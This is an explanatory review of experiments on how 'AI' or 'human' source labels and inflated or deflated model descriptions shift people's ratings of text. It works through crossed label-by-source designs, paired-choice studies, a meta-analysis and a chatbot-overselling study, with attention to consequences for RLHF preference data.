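# How source labels and expectations change human ratings of language model outputs

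## What a source-label experiment measures

A source-label experiment tests whether people rate the same text differently when they are told different things about who or what wrote it. In the simplest version, the experimenter takes one passage, prints "written by a human" above some copies and "generated by AI" above others, and compares the ratings. These experiments are relevant to language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, because developers rely on human ratings to train and rank these models.

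A rater is anyone who scores an output, chooses between outputs or says whether an answer is correct. Lambert (2025) describes the common formats in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook on training models from such judgments. The rater may score a single reply from 1 to 5 or press a thumbs-up button in a chat window. Most often, the rater sees two replies and marks on a scale which one is better and by how much. Preference data consists of records of which of two outputs people preferred. These preferences are relative, and Lambert notes that the preferred reply can be wrong as long as it is better than the alternative.

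Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) uses these records to change a model. Developers start with a model that can already follow instructions. They collect preference data and fit a second model, the reward model, to predict which reply people will prefer. Then they have the language model write many replies, score each one with the reward model, and adjust the language model to make high-scoring replies more likely, which produces a preference-trained model. This procedure doesn't account for why a rater preferred a reply, so if raters tend to prefer replies that they believe come from a person or a famous model, the reward model may learn whatever features of the text are associated with that belief.

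Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, treat this as a measurement problem. RLHF assumes that each rater has a preference and that the rating task captures it. They argue that people often form preferences on the spot from wording and context, especially on value-laden questions, so a reward model may learn incidental effects of the set-up. Raters are also inconsistent. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten participants repeated 75 comparisons after three days and favoured the same reply in 68.0% of them. The sample is small, but the figure suggests that many comparisons are close, and even a weak belief about the source could change a rater's choice in a close one. That choice may then count as much as a clear preference, since several RLHF projects reduce the graded scale to a win or loss before training.

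The usual precaution is blinding, which means hiding the source from the rater. *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026) removed model names, generation settings and any other identifying data from the text before its 16 annotators saw it. This leaves a model's habits of phrasing in place, and blinding fails if a rater can identify the source from them.

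### Text, label, expectation and guess

Four things can differ from one rating to the next, and a study may change several of them at once. The first is the text, which depends on its actual source. The second is the source label, which is what the experimenter tells the rater about the source, truly or falsely. The third is the rater's expectation, which is what the rater believes, before reading, about how good or reliable the output will be. The fourth is the inferred source, a guess the rater may make from the text about where it came from.

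Raters may miss or doubt a source label. In *Know Your Author*, Todasco and Cesare (2026) either put an author line directly above a very short story or left it out, then asked 300 readers who had written the story. Forty-three answered incorrectly, and all but one of them passed a comprehension question about the story. By contrast, in *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (2025), 94.6% of the participants who saw a label believed it. In *Label Over Logic?* (2026), several participants who saw a human label on comments suspected AI because the writing seemed too polished, while some who saw an AI label inferred a human author from typos and emotional language. A reported label effect is therefore the effect of showing the label, averaged over raters who believed it and raters who missed or doubted it.

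An experiment can also change people's expectations while keeping the AI label the same. In *Rating the Pitch, Not the Product*, Morabito, McDonald and colleagues (2026) showed people, before they used a chatbot, a page describing it as stronger or weaker than it really was. Everyone knew they were using AI.

Researchers can measure raters' guesses about the source only by asking for them. In *Too Good to Be Real?* (2026), 100 annotators saw pairs of answers, one from a model and one from a real user of a question-and-answer site, without knowing which was which. They marked which answer looked more like a real user's and, separately, which they would rather endorse. Both questions were on the same page, so the first may have made annotators think about the source while they answered the second. Researchers can avoid this by asking for the guess later, but then they have to rely on raters'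 memory.

### Quality, trust and correctness

A rating also depends on what the rater is asked. Quality is how good the rater finds the text, trust is how far the rater believes the author or system, and judged correctness is whether the rater thinks an answer is right. A rater can find an explanation well written, distrust whoever produced it and still think it correct. Reliance goes beyond these judgments and means acting on the output.

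The same label can affect these outcomes differently. In *AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content* (2025), an AI label lowered judged accuracy and had limited effects on anything else. Morabito and colleagues scored people's impressions of the chatbot separately from the work they produced with it, and only the impressions changed with the description. In their survey *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024), Noels, Rogiers and colleagues similarly distinguish a measured change in attitude or behaviour from a stand-in such as how persuasive a message seemed.

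Correctness ratings need particular care because a lower average may mean that raters became stricter with every answer or that they got better at identifying the wrong ones.

### Crossing the true source with the stated source

If a study compares human texts labeled as human with model texts labeled as AI, and the model texts score higher, the comparison cannot show how much of the difference comes from the texts and how much from the labels. Experimenters who vary only one of these learn about only that one. Mitrevska, Donat and colleagues (2026) explain this problem for photographs of faces in *EEG and Eye-Tracking Evidence That AI Disclosure Shapes Face Evaluation*, and the same logic applies to text. No comparison can show an effect of actual origin if every item has the same origin, and if raters see no label, their beliefs about origin vary unobserved.

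The remedy is to cross the two factors so that texts from each source appear under each label, which means some labels must be false. *Human Bias in the Face of AI* (Zhu, Weissburg and colleagues, 2024), for example, swapped the labels in one of its conditions. Two sources and two labels give four cells, with mean ratings $Y_{HH}$, $Y_{HA}$, $Y_{AH}$ and $Y_{AA}$. The first letter stands for the source and the second for the label, so $Y_{HA}$ is the mean rating of human-written text under an AI label.

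The label effect is the change in rating when the label goes from "human" to "AI" and the text stays fixed, averaged over the two kinds of text:

$$\text{label effect} = \tfrac{1}{2}\left[(Y_{HA}-Y_{HH})+(Y_{AA}-Y_{AH})\right]$$

The source effect is the change when the text goes from human-written to model-written and the label stays fixed:

$$\text{source effect} = \tfrac{1}{2}\left[(Y_{AH}-Y_{HH})+(Y_{AA}-Y_{HA})\right]$$

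The interaction is the amount by which the label effect on model text differs from the label effect on human text:

$$\text{interaction} = (Y_{AA}-Y_{AH})-(Y_{HA}-Y_{HH})$$

An interaction of zero means that the label shifts ratings of both kinds of text equally, so one number describes its effect. Otherwise, the effect of an AI label depends on the text's actual source.

In a between-subjects design, each rater sees only one condition, so raters can't compare labels and guess the experiment's purpose, but differences between lenient and severe raters add noise. In a within-subjects design, each rater sees every condition and serves as their own comparison, which removes much of that noise but makes the purpose easier to guess.

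### A worked example: advice on a breakup

*Human attribution of empathic behaviour to AI systems* (Festor, Snels and Kleinberg, 2026) applied the crossed design to relationship advice. Its 100 texts, half written by people and half by OpenAI's GPT-4, advised a friend facing a possible breakup. In the second of two experiments, 255 participants saw only AI labels and 245 saw only human labels. Each participant rated five texts drawn at random from all 100. The design was therefore mixed, with the label varying between participants and the source varying within participants. Every page repeated the label, with an emoji to reinforce it.

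For overall quality, participants marked from 1 to 5 how far they agreed that they would be satisfied to receive the advice. The model's texts averaged 4.05 and the human ones 3.46. Advice under a human label averaged 3.91 and advice under an AI label 3.60. The four cells behind those averages are these:

| Text written by | "Human" label | "AI" label | Change under the AI label |
|---|---|---|---|
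| People | 3.67 | 3.28 | −0.39 |
| GPT-4 | 4.13 | 3.95 | −0.18 |
| Model's lead | 0.46 | 0.67 | |

Applying the formulas to the cells gives a source effect of about 0.57 and a label effect of about −0.29. The pooled averages give 0.59 and −0.31, presumably because of rounding and unequal cell sizes. Either way, the source effect was about twice the label effect in size. Both effects were statistically significant (p < .001 for the source and p = .002 for the label), where p is the probability of a result at least this extreme if there were no real effect.

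The AI label lowered ratings of human writing more than ratings of GPT-4's (an interaction of 0.21). Festor and colleagues count this difference as non-significant (p = .096), so it may be due to chance. But it is not small relative to the label effect, and the data do not show that the label lowers ratings of both kinds of text equally. If the difference is real, a study using only human texts would have found a drop in ratings about twice as large as a study using only GPT-4's.

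In the table, model text with an AI label scored 3.95 and human text with a human label scored 3.67. An experiment with only honest labels would have found a lead of 0.28 for the model. That lead is the sum of the source effect and the label effect, so readers could not have told from it that the label had hidden half of the model's advantage.

Participants also rated three kinds of empathy, and the effects of a text's actual source and its label differed among them. For cognitive empathy, whether the author seems to detect the other person's emotional state, GPT-4's texts scored 4.17 and human texts 3.50, and the label made no significant difference. For motivational empathy, whether the author seems moved to engage with the person, GPT-4's texts scored 4.28 and human texts 3.93, again with no significant label effect. For emotional empathy, whether the author seems to experience similar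 emotions or situations, the actual source made no detectable difference, but ratings fell from 3.41 under the human label to 3.08 under the AI label. Readers may have reasoned that an AI has never been through something like a breakup. Festor and colleagues describe their results overall as a resistance to bias against AI. That description is fair for GPT-4's lead in quality, which persisted despite the AI label, but too strong for the ratings themselves, because the AI label lowered ratings of both quality and emotional empathy in this experiment.

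Two of the researchers' choices limit how widely the results apply. They took advice texts from an earlier project and kept the 50 by GPT-4 and the 50 by people that other readers had judged most human, all written under instructions to sound human. The source effect therefore compares unusually human-sounding GPT-4 advice with unusually human-sounding human advice. The researchers also removed the 103 of 616 participants who could not recall their label, so the label effect applies to people who noticed and remembered the label, and it may overstate the effect on a reader who skims. Removing people after random assignment can also unbalance the groups. The first experiment, which had a weaker label and a third group with no label, lost 288 of 931 participants to the recall check and ended with groups of 268, 218 and 155.

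### Why a study needs an unlabelled control

A gap of 0.31 between the ratings of texts labeled "AI" and texts labeled "human" could mean that the "AI" label lowers ratings, that the "human" label raises them, or both. To distinguish these effects, the experimenter needs a group that rates the same texts with no label.

Zhang and Gosline (2023), in *Human favoritism, not AI aversion*, had 1,203 participants rate advertisements and campaign messages by consulting-firm professionals, by GPT-4 and by the two in combination. One group read nothing about human or AI authors, while another read the true origin of each piece. Knowing that a professional alone had written a text raised satisfaction with it by 0.09 on a 7-point scale (p = .003). Knowing that GPT-4 had written a text changed satisfaction by −0.05, which was not significant (p = .35). The satisfaction ratings only weakly support the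 title's claim, because the two effects are similar in size, and one of them reaching significance does not show that they differ. The amount participants would pay differed more clearly, rising by about a fifth for labelled human work and hardly changing for labelled AI work. Because all the labels were true, the experiment could not show whether a human label would have helped GPT-4's texts too.

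The first advice experiment gives weak evidence in the other direction. Compared with no label, a human label raised quality ratings by 0.04 or 0.05, while an AI label lowered them by 0.08 for human texts and 0.17 for GPT-4's. The overall label effect (p = .038) did not meet the researchers' significance threshold of .01, so it cannot overturn the earlier result.

Readers who see no label still have beliefs about the source. Todasco and Cesare expected unlabelled stories to score between the human-labelled and AI-labelled copies, but the unlabelled ones scored lowest, at 4.37 on a 7-point index, against 4.52 with the AI label and 4.72 with the human one. None of the differences was significant. The researchers point out that they had removed the whole author line, so the unlabelled copies differed from the others both in the information they gave about the author and in whether they listed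 an author at all. They suggest using a neutral line such as "Author: Anonymous" instead.

Readers also estimated how long the story had taken to write. The typical estimate was 6 minutes with the AI label, 148 with the human label, and 75 with no label. The last two did not differ significantly, so readers without a label seem to have assumed something close to a human author. If they had assumed a machine wrote the story, comparing the AI label with no label would have shown a smaller penalty for the AI label on the same text.

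## The same text labelled "AI" or "human"

The breakup-advice experiment tested one kind of writing. Other researchers have run similar tests on encyclopaedia paragraphs, news summaries, poems, short stories, health information and political news. Most found that an AI label lowers ratings, but the size of the drop varies widely. Some of that variation comes from whether raters choose between two texts shown side by side, each with its own label, or score a single labelled text.

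### Choosing between two texts

The paired experiments most closely resemble the preference data that developers collect. Zhu and colleagues took 200 items from each of three public datasets: introductions to Wikipedia articles, news stories with short human-written summaries, and controversial topics with a human-written persuasive paragraph. Three models (GPT-4o, Claude 2 and the small Llama 3.1 8B) each wrote a counterpart to every human text, giving 600 pairs per task. Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid jobs, then chose the more readable paragraph, the clearer and more relevant summary, or the paragraph that better supported the argument. Three workers judged each pair with no source labels, three with correct labels and three with swapped labels, for a total of 16,200 judgments.

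Haverals and Martin (2026), in *The Human-Authorship Halo*, used the same three conditions to study judgments of literary style. Raymond Queneau's *Exercises in Style* (1947) retells one dull incident on a bus in 99 styles. Haverals and Martin took 30 of the retellings from Barbara Wright's English translation and had GPT-4 write its own version of each from a plain account of the incident and a one-line instruction. Each of 556 participants saw five pairs and picked the passage that better matched the named style. Thirteen AI models did the same task, because developers increasingly use models as judges in place of people.

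The table gives the share of choices that went to the AI-written text. The last column is the gain in that share when the text's label changes from "AI" to "human".

| Task and judges | No labels | Correct labels | Swapped labels | Gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rephrasing, online workers | 51.2% | 35.2% | 68.4% | 33.2 |
| Summaries, online workers | 55.0% | 39.2% | 76.5% | 37.3 |
| Persuasion, online workers | 51.1% | 36.3% | 68.4% | 32.1 |
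| Literary style, people | 55.3% | 47.8% | 61.5% | 13.7 |
| Literary style, AI models | 49.4% | 29.8% | 64.1% | 34.3 |

Without labels, every group of judges split almost evenly. With labels, each group moved towards whichever text had the human label, and Zhu and colleagues' result held for all three models that wrote the texts. Zhu and colleagues describe the shift for rephrasing as a 32.9% increase. This is a relative change, as the share of choices for the human text rose 16 percentage points, from 48.8% to 64.8%.

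These gains look much larger than the label effects in rating studies, partly because a small shift in opinion can flip many close choices. A simple model of choice puts the two on the same scale. Suppose that each text makes an impression of a certain strength, that impressions vary from one judgment to the next with a standard deviation of 1, and that the rater picks the text with the stronger impression. Let λ be the amount by which a human label, in place of an AI label, strengthens the impression. Swapping the labels in a pair raises one text by λ and lowers the other by λ, so the difference between them moves by 2λ. The standard deviation of that difference is √2. If $z(p)$ is the value below which a share $p$ of a standard normal distribution lies, then

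$$\lambda = \frac{z(p_{\text{swapped}})-z(p_{\text{correct}})}{\sqrt{2}}$$

For the people judging literary style, λ is about 0.25 standard deviations. For the online workers, it is about 0.6 for rephrasing and persuasion, and 0.7 for summaries. In this crude model, a label effect of 0.25 standard deviations can change about one choice in seven when the texts are otherwise well matched.

In both experiments, every labelled pair had one human label and one AI label, so the results can't separate a penalty for AI from a bonus for humans. The human label in the literary experiment named Queneau and his translator, while the AI label named GPT-4, so part of the 13.7 points among human judges may reflect Queneau's reputation. Haverals and Martin later found the same pattern with the plain labels "Human-authored" and "AI-authored", but only with AI judges. In the experiment on online workers, the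 group without labels had to guess which text was human before choosing, so those workers were already thinking about authorship. They guessed wrong 43% of the time for summaries and half the time for the other tasks. The guessing affects the first column of the table but not the gap between correct and swapped labels.

People may rely less on a label when they can check the text against a rule. One of Queneau's exercises is a lipogram that avoids the letter "e". Wright's translation follows the rule, while GPT-4's version breaks it nine times. With correct labels, 12 of 31 people chose GPT-4's version. When it was labelled human, 6 of 33 did, the opposite of the usual shift, though these numbers are too small to prove much. The AI judges shifted in the usual direction, from 11 of 38 to 23 of 36, and one of them praised GPT-4's version for omitting the letter.

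All 13 AI judges shifted more than the people did. In a second experiment, 14 models judged passages by one another and by Queneau. They chose the AI passage 39.9% of the time with correct labels and 65.7% with swapped ones. Across 5,846 pairs of verdicts in which only the labels differed, the judge reversed its choice in 32.5%, and its stated reasons usually reversed too. With correct labels, the judges praised Wright's heavy phonetic spelling of a Cockney accent as authentic. With the labels swapped, one called the same passage "nearly incomprehensible". Haverals and Martin suggest that the models acquired a bias against AI writing during training, including training on human preferences. That is plausible, but a proper test would compare the same model before and after preference training, which these experiments did not do.

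### Rating one text at a time

When raters compare texts side by side, they can see that the experiment is about human and AI authors. Raj, Berg and Seamans, who began their research soon after ChatGPT's release, avoided this by showing each participant one text with one label. They reported in a 2023 working paper, *Art-ificial Intelligence*, that disclosing AI authorship made no meaningful difference to ratings of short stories but lowered ratings of emotional first-person poems. They suggested that people object to AI writing when the content seems distinctly human.

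The group's own follow-up did not support the idea. *The Artificial Intelligence Disclosure Penalty*, by Raj, Berg and Seamans in the *Journal of Experimental Psychology: General*, reports sixteen experiments from March 2023 to June 2024. They had 27,491 participants, according to *People consistently devalue creative writing generated by artificial intelligence* (Dolan, 2026). ChatGPT wrote the texts in all but one experiment. Typically, half or more of the readers were told that an AI had written their text or helped to write it, and the others were told that a person had, usually "a participant in a prior study". The AI label lowered evaluations by 6.2% on average, according to Michigan Ross' *Readers Less Favorable Toward AI-Generated Creative Writing, Berg Research Finds*.

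Most of the experiments were attempts to eliminate this penalty. The group first varied the content, comparing first-person with third-person narration, poetry with prose, different emotional tones, and stories about humans with stories about animals, aliens and robots. Some of these changes seemed to matter in one experiment but not again. In one experiment the penalty was smaller for stories about aliens (p = .024 for creativity), but in the next, with amended stories, that advantage disappeared and the penalty was larger for stories about animals. With this many tests, a few will be significant by chance alone, so the sensible reading is that none of these features reliably changed the penalty.

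In one experiment with 3,590 participants, some judged the text's artistry and others its objective quality and coherence, and the penalty for the AI label was about the same for both. This doesn't fit well with the common view that people resist AI mainly in matters of taste. In another experiment, participants first read an article about AI's impressive emotional or cognitive abilities, which did not shrink the penalty either. The group also gave the AI a name, a gender and a picture. In the first strong version of this test, humanising the AI increased the penalty on the story's appeal (p = .006), but two further experiments did not reproduce this.

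Readers who were told that a person had written a story using an AI model rated it about as low as readers who were told that the AI had written it alone. The final experiment used five winning stories from a writing competition, dating from 2018 to 2022 and presumably written without AI. Relative to the human label, the AI label lowered the stories' appeal by 0.393 and the collaboration label lowered it by 0.390. Since the penalty also appeared on prize-winning human writing, it doesn't depend on the clumsiness of ChatGPT's prose.

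A failure to find a difference is weaker evidence than it may seem. Testing whether a change shrinks the penalty requires comparing two penalties, each of which is an uncertain difference between two groups. The smaller experiments in the series, some with about 900 participants, could easily have failed to detect an adjustment that cut a 6% penalty by a third. Raj and colleagues show convincingly that the penalty persisted under many conditions, but not that it was the same size in all of them.

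### AI as editor and AI as author

Li, Liang and colleagues (2024), in *How Does the Disclosure of AI Assistance Affect the Perceptions of Writing?*, told some raters how the writer and ChatGPT had divided the work, which the collaboration label in that series did not state. They collected 407 short argumentative essays and creative stories from online workers. Some workers wrote alone, others wrote their own drafts and used ChatGPT only to polish them, and a third group had ChatGPT produce the draft and then directed the revisions. A separate group of 786 raters scored six articles each, from 1 to 5 stars. About half of the raters knew how each article had been written.

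Disclosing that ChatGPT had written the draft lowered quality ratings for both essays and stories (p < .001). Disclosing that it had only edited the text lowered ratings for stories (p = .011) but made no significant difference for essays. Disclosing that a person had written the article alone made no significant difference. All the disclosures were true, and each rater in the disclosure group saw only one kind of article, so no rater could compare an AI-drafted essay with an unassisted one.

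These results differ somewhat from those of the creative-writing series, in which any AI involvement seemed to lower a story's ratings about as much as full AI authorship. Unlike readers in the series, raters in this experiment learned exactly what the AI had done. A phrase such as "using an AI model" leaves readers to guess, and many may imagine that the model did most of the work. The kind of text matters too. The clearest exception to the penalty was the edited essay, and the series included no essays. Both projects tested stories, and both found that partial AI involvement lowered their ratings.

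Li and colleagues also found that scores for the same essay varied more when raters knew that ChatGPT had drafted it (p = .004). Raters who were confident in their own writing lowered their scores for AI-drafted essays by 0.32 stars on average, and less confident raters lowered theirs by 0.23. The confidence intervals overlap heavily, so this is only weak evidence that raters' confidence matters. The drop sometimes varied more with raters' experience of ChatGPT. Raters unfamiliar with it lowered their scores for AI-drafted essays by 0.39 stars and accounted for most of the drop. But for stories that ChatGPT had only edited, the drop came mainly from raters who knew ChatGPT well, so these results don't establish that familiarity removes the drop.

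A drop of a few tenths of a star can change which texts rank highest. Disclosure significantly reduced the share of ChatGPT-drafted texts among the top 10% and top 20% of essays, but it hardly changed the ranking of stories. A label effect that is small on average may still strongly affect which texts a system selects if it keeps only the best-rated outputs.

### Accuracy, interest and persuasion

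The experiments described so far measured quality or preference. A label can lower one kind of judgment without changing another, and the best evidence for this comes from the UK. Most label experiments recruit volunteers from online panels, who may differ from the wider public. *AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content* instead used a probability sample of 3,861 British adults, drawn at random from a list of addresses. Participants read a news article about universal basic income (a regular payment to everyone, whatever their income), laid out like a page on the BBC website. A random half also saw a note at the end stating that ChatGPT had generated the article.

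The note lowered the article's perceived accuracy by 0.163 on a 5-point scale (p < .001) and interest in the policy by 0.096 on a 4-point scale (p < .01). Support for the policy did not change detectably (−0.022, p = .616), nor did general concern about online misinformation (−0.014, p = .742).

One possible reason is that views on a policy rest on long-standing political commitments that a single article doesn't change. But the experiment had no group that answered the questions without reading an article, so it can't show whether the article persuaded anyone. If it persuaded nobody, there was no persuasive effect for the label to reduce.

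*Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* deals with this problem by measuring support before and after reading. GPT-4o wrote messages in favour of four little-known policies, such as allowing colleges to pay student athletes. The 1,601 American participants were told that an expert AI model wrote their message, that a human policy expert wrote it, or nothing about its author. Support rose by an average of 9.74 points on a scale from 0 to 100, so the messages did persuade. The gain was 1.04 points smaller with the AI label than with the human label, but the difference was not statistically significant (p = .27).

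The 95% confidence interval for that difference, roughly the range of true values compatible with the data, runs from a loss of 2.89 points to a gain of 0.80. So the AI label may have had no effect, or it may have reduced the message's persuasive effect by almost a third. Among participants who believed their label, the estimated loss was 1.82 points and close to significance (p = .063). In the comparison with unlabelled messages, which the researchers consider more relevant to disclosure laws, the difference was almost exactly zero.

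However, this experiment does not show that a label can lower perceived accuracy without reducing persuasion, because perceived accuracy did not differ between the labels either. The wording may be part of the reason, since participants read about an "expert" model, a more flattering description than the plain "ChatGPT" in the UK study. The evidence for the claim therefore combines one experiment that found a drop in perceived accuracy with another that found no difference in persuasion. The inference is reasonable, but a single experiment showing both would be much better evidence.

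Sun, Ma and colleagues (2025) varied the true source of health information and its label independently in an online survey of 142 people and a laboratory study of 40. Participants trusted information from a language model more than information from human professionals, but they trusted the same information more when it was labelled as coming from a professional than when it was labelled as AI. The breakup-advice results showed the same pattern. The type of health question made no significant difference to trust.

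### The pooled estimate and its wide range

The largest meta-analysis on this subject combines 440 effect sizes from 172 studies, with 76,142 participants in total, on how consumers respond to things labelled as AI. It expresses each effect as Cohen's d, the difference between the AI and human conditions divided by the standard deviation of the responses. A negative value means that people responded less favourably to AI. The average d is −0.21 (95% confidence interval −0.29 to −0.14), which is small by convention.

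The true effects vary widely between studies. The analysis gives a 95% prediction interval of −1.20 to 0.78, the range in which the true effect of one new study would probably fall. The confidence interval instead gives the plausible values for the average effect across all studies. Adding studies narrows the confidence interval but does little to narrow the prediction interval if the true effects really differ. In this analysis, the true effects have a standard deviation of about 0.5, more than twice the size of the average. If they follow a bell curve, about one in three is positive, meaning that people responded better to the AI label.

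The pooled figure of −0.21 is of little use for predicting the result of any particular experiment. A new study could find a very large penalty for AI, no effect, or a clear preference for AI and still be consistent with the pooled evidence. About 96% of the variation in results reflects real differences between effects rather than sampling error. More than half of that real variation is among effects within the same article, which suggests that the choice of outcome, task or wording matters at least as much as who ran the study.

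Several patterns fit the experiments above. Effects were larger for feelings (−0.31) than for actions and intentions (−0.22) or thoughts (−0.11), and the gap between feelings and thoughts was significant (p = .002). The penalty was close to zero (−0.05) for AI with limited autonomy but −0.28 for AI that worked extensively on its own, which resembles the contrast between editing and drafting. The penalty was only slightly larger for subjective tasks than for objective ones, and the difference was not significant (p = .37). This fits the creative-writing series, where instructions about artistry and objectivity had no effect.

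The penalty has also shrunk, from an average of −0.42 for effects in the 2015–2019 group to −0.12 for those from 2020 onwards. In the later group, the figure for thoughts is 0.02, which is not significantly different from zero (p = .75), but feelings (−0.17) and behaviour (−0.19) still showed a penalty. This decline is weak evidence about how people rate text from current language models. The articles date from 2002 to 2023, so few of them could have tested ChatGPT or anything like it. Nearly half of the effects concern "algorithms", and most of the rest concern AI systems and assistants in fields such as operations, finance and health care. People's reactions to an algorithm that picks investments are a poor guide to their reactions to a poem. The creative-writing experiments ran in 2023 and 2024 and found a persistent penalty on ratings that included quality and creativity.

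### Why the label lowers ratings

One explanation is that people value the work that went into a text. Todasco and Cesare's readers thought a story had taken far less time to write when it had an AI label. Li and colleagues suggest that raters give less credit to writers who let ChatGPT produce the draft, and those writers did spend less time. The raters also decided which writers deserved a bonus payment, so it would have been natural for them to judge the writer as well as the article. However, the experiment did not measure how much effort raters thought each writer had made.

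The creative-writing series measured such beliefs by asking participants in several experiments to rate how authentic the text was and, in some, the effort behind it. The researchers then used mediation analysis to test whether the label changed a belief and whether the label's effect on ratings disappeared after accounting for that belief. Perceived authenticity met both conditions in every experiment that included it, and Raj and colleagues treat it as the main explanation.

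Many other measures passed the same test. Depending on the experiment, the penalty also disappeared after accounting for perceived effort, how much the reader liked the author, or how well the author seemed to understand human feelings. A reader who dislikes a text because of its label may rate it lower on every question, and then any of those ratings will appear to explain the penalty. Raj and colleagues respond that authenticity still predicts ratings after accounting for the other measures. This supports their explanation, but the experiments never randomly assigned readers to believe that a text was authentic or inauthentic. A cleaner test would keep the human label and vary the stated effort, for example by telling readers that a person wrote the same story in five minutes or over five days.

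Mediation analysis is better at casting doubt on an explanation than at confirming one. Zhu and colleagues suspected that people prefer text labelled as human because of "human ego", a reluctance to give up their creative superiority. In two of the creative-writing experiments, participants answered questions about whether AI threatened their identity, and their answers did not account for the penalty for AI labels. Fear of factual errors doesn't explain much of the penalty either. Zhu and colleagues noticed no invented facts in a sample of the models' texts, and raters penalised even paragraphs that merely rephrased a text they could see. Raters may still distrust AI in general without finding a specific mistake.

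#### A penalty for AI or a bonus for humans

Zhang and Gosline argued that readers favour humans more than they object to AI, but the other experiments give this view mixed support. In Li and colleagues' study, learning about AI drafting lowered an article's ratings, while learning that a person had written it without help did not significantly raise them. The UK experiment compared the AI label with no label, so the drop in perceived accuracy is a penalty for AI, not a bonus for human authorship.

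Whether labels produce a penalty for AI or a bonus for human authorship may depend on what readers assume when there is no label. If they already think a person wrote the text, a human label tells them nothing new, and only the AI label can change the rating. Readers probably assume this about an article that looks like BBC news. When readers are less sure, a human label also tells them something. In the persuasion experiment, 39% of participants who saw no label thought a person had written the message and 31% thought an AI had. If more readers come to suspect AI by default, the bonus for a human label should grow and the penalty for an AI label should shrink, even if attitudes to AI stay the same.

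The AI penalty also depends on the human author's expertise. In the meta-analysis it was −0.27 when the comparison was with a human expert and essentially zero (0.01) with a non-expert. Zhang and Gosline's human authors were consulting professionals, so part of their human bonus may reflect expertise. Expertise cannot explain the whole penalty, though, because the creative-writing series mostly used an anonymous earlier participant as the human author and still found one.

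#### Demand effects and the design of the experiment

A demand effect occurs when participants work out what an experiment is testing and give the answer they think the researcher wants. Someone who sees two texts marked "Human Generated" and "AI Generated" will probably realise that the researcher is interested in the difference. The direction of the effect is harder to predict, because some raters may think the researcher expects them to prefer the human text, while others may try to show that they are fair to AI.

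Demand effects probably do not account for the whole penalty. The creative-writing participants saw only one text and one label, so they had no contrast to react to, yet they still rated AI-labelled texts lower. The UK experiment tested this less directly. Before the article, a random half of the participants read a short passage about generative AI and its growing use in news. This gave them a better chance of guessing the topic, so a demand effect should have made their penalty larger, but it was 0.160 points smaller (p < .05). The reported figures imply an accuracy penalty of roughly 0.24 points for people who had not read the passage and 0.08 for people who had. The researchers guess that the neutral passage made generative AI seem more normal.

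In the meta-analysis, the average effect was −0.38 in within-subjects studies and −0.19 in between-subjects studies, a significant difference (p = .040). Demand could explain this, but there are at least two other possible explanations. People may find it hard to say how much an AI label should matter until they have a human label to compare it with, so they may have a real preference that a single rating misses. The difference could also be partly statistical, because some analysts divide a within-subjects effect by the standard deviation of people's changes between conditions. If people are fairly consistent across conditions, that number is smaller than the ordinary standard deviation, and the same raw difference produces a larger d. Only 47 of the 440 effects came from within-subjects designs, and those studies may also differ from the rest in subject matter.

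The paired experiments have features of both designs. Zhu and colleagues, like Haverals and Martin, assigned each person to a single labelling condition per task, which is a between-subjects design, but everyone in the labelled conditions saw a human label and an AI label together. A rater who compares two replies for a preference dataset is in the same position if the sources are visible. Whether the larger or the smaller penalty applies to that rater depends on why the two designs give different results. If direct comparison reveals a real preference, the larger figure is the better guide to the effect on the data. If raters are only trying to please the researcher, the larger figure overstates the penalty they would apply in ordinary paid work.

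## Telling people the model is newer or stronger

People who open a chatbot know that an AI will write the replies, so they learn little from the label "AI". They may still have seen claims about how good this particular model is in launch posts, benchmark results or rankings. These claims matter for preference data because developers mostly use human ratings to compare models with each other, not with people.

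### One chatbot, three descriptions

Morabito and colleagues recruited 162 US workers through Prolific, an online panel, and gave each a chatbot running on one of six models. Three models came from OpenAI (GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-5) and three from Anthropic (Claude 3 Haiku, Claude 3.5 Haiku and Claude Sonnet 4). The researchers used public rankings to sort each company's models into bottom, middle and top tiers.

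Before chatting, each participant saw a landing page that named a model, gave its release year and knowledge cutoff date, scored it from 1 to 4 for reasoning, speed and creativity, and compared it with the company's other models. The reasoning and creativity scores came from the model's rank on LMArena, a public leaderboard based on users' votes. The page could describe any of the company's three model tiers, regardless of which model was running. Oversold participants read about a stronger model than the one they used, undersold participants read about a weaker one, and matched participants read an accurate description.

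| Model in use | Page describes bottom tier | Page describes middle tier | Page describes top tier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bottom tier | Matched | Oversold | Oversold |
| Middle tier | Undersold | Matched | Oversold |
| Top tier | Undersold | Undersold | Matched |

Each cell had 18 people, nine for each company. Everyone had to pass a short quiz before completing three tasks with the chatbot, always in the same order. They tried to recreate a target picture, wrote a message applying for a sales job, and turned sets of letters into funny acronyms. Each task required at least five minutes of chatting, and the best entry for each task won $10.

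Participants rated the model before the first task and again after the last. One questionnaire covered usefulness and ease of use on a 5-point scale. The other covered perceived intelligence on a 7-point scale, with items such as "incompetent" to "competent". These are the averages before use:

| Group | Usefulness and ease of use (1–5) | Perceived intelligence (1–7) |
|---|---|---|
| Oversold | 4.21 | 5.46 |
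| Matched | 4.05 | 5.33 |
| Undersold | 3.96 | 4.79 |

The oversold and undersold groups differed significantly on both measures, by 0.43 standard deviations for usefulness (p = .029) and 0.66 for intelligence (p = .0009). Most of the intelligence gap came from the undersold group, which rated intelligence well below the matched group (p = .007), while the oversold group rated it about the same as the matched group (p = .53). The difference in ratings between people who read the best and worst descriptions was probably larger than these figures, because a third of the oversold group and a third of the undersold group read about a middle-tier model.

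Participants gave these ratings before using the chatbot, so the ratings show only that they believed what the page said. Ratings given after use are more relevant to preference data, because people comparing outputs have read them.

### Whether the gap survived use

After the three tasks, the undersold group thought more highly of its chatbot than before, the oversold group thought less of it, and the matched group's opinion fell slightly. Morabito and colleagues conclude that the gap narrowed but did not close. Their data support the narrowing well, since among people using models of the same tier, impressions changed less favourably the higher the tier shown on the page.

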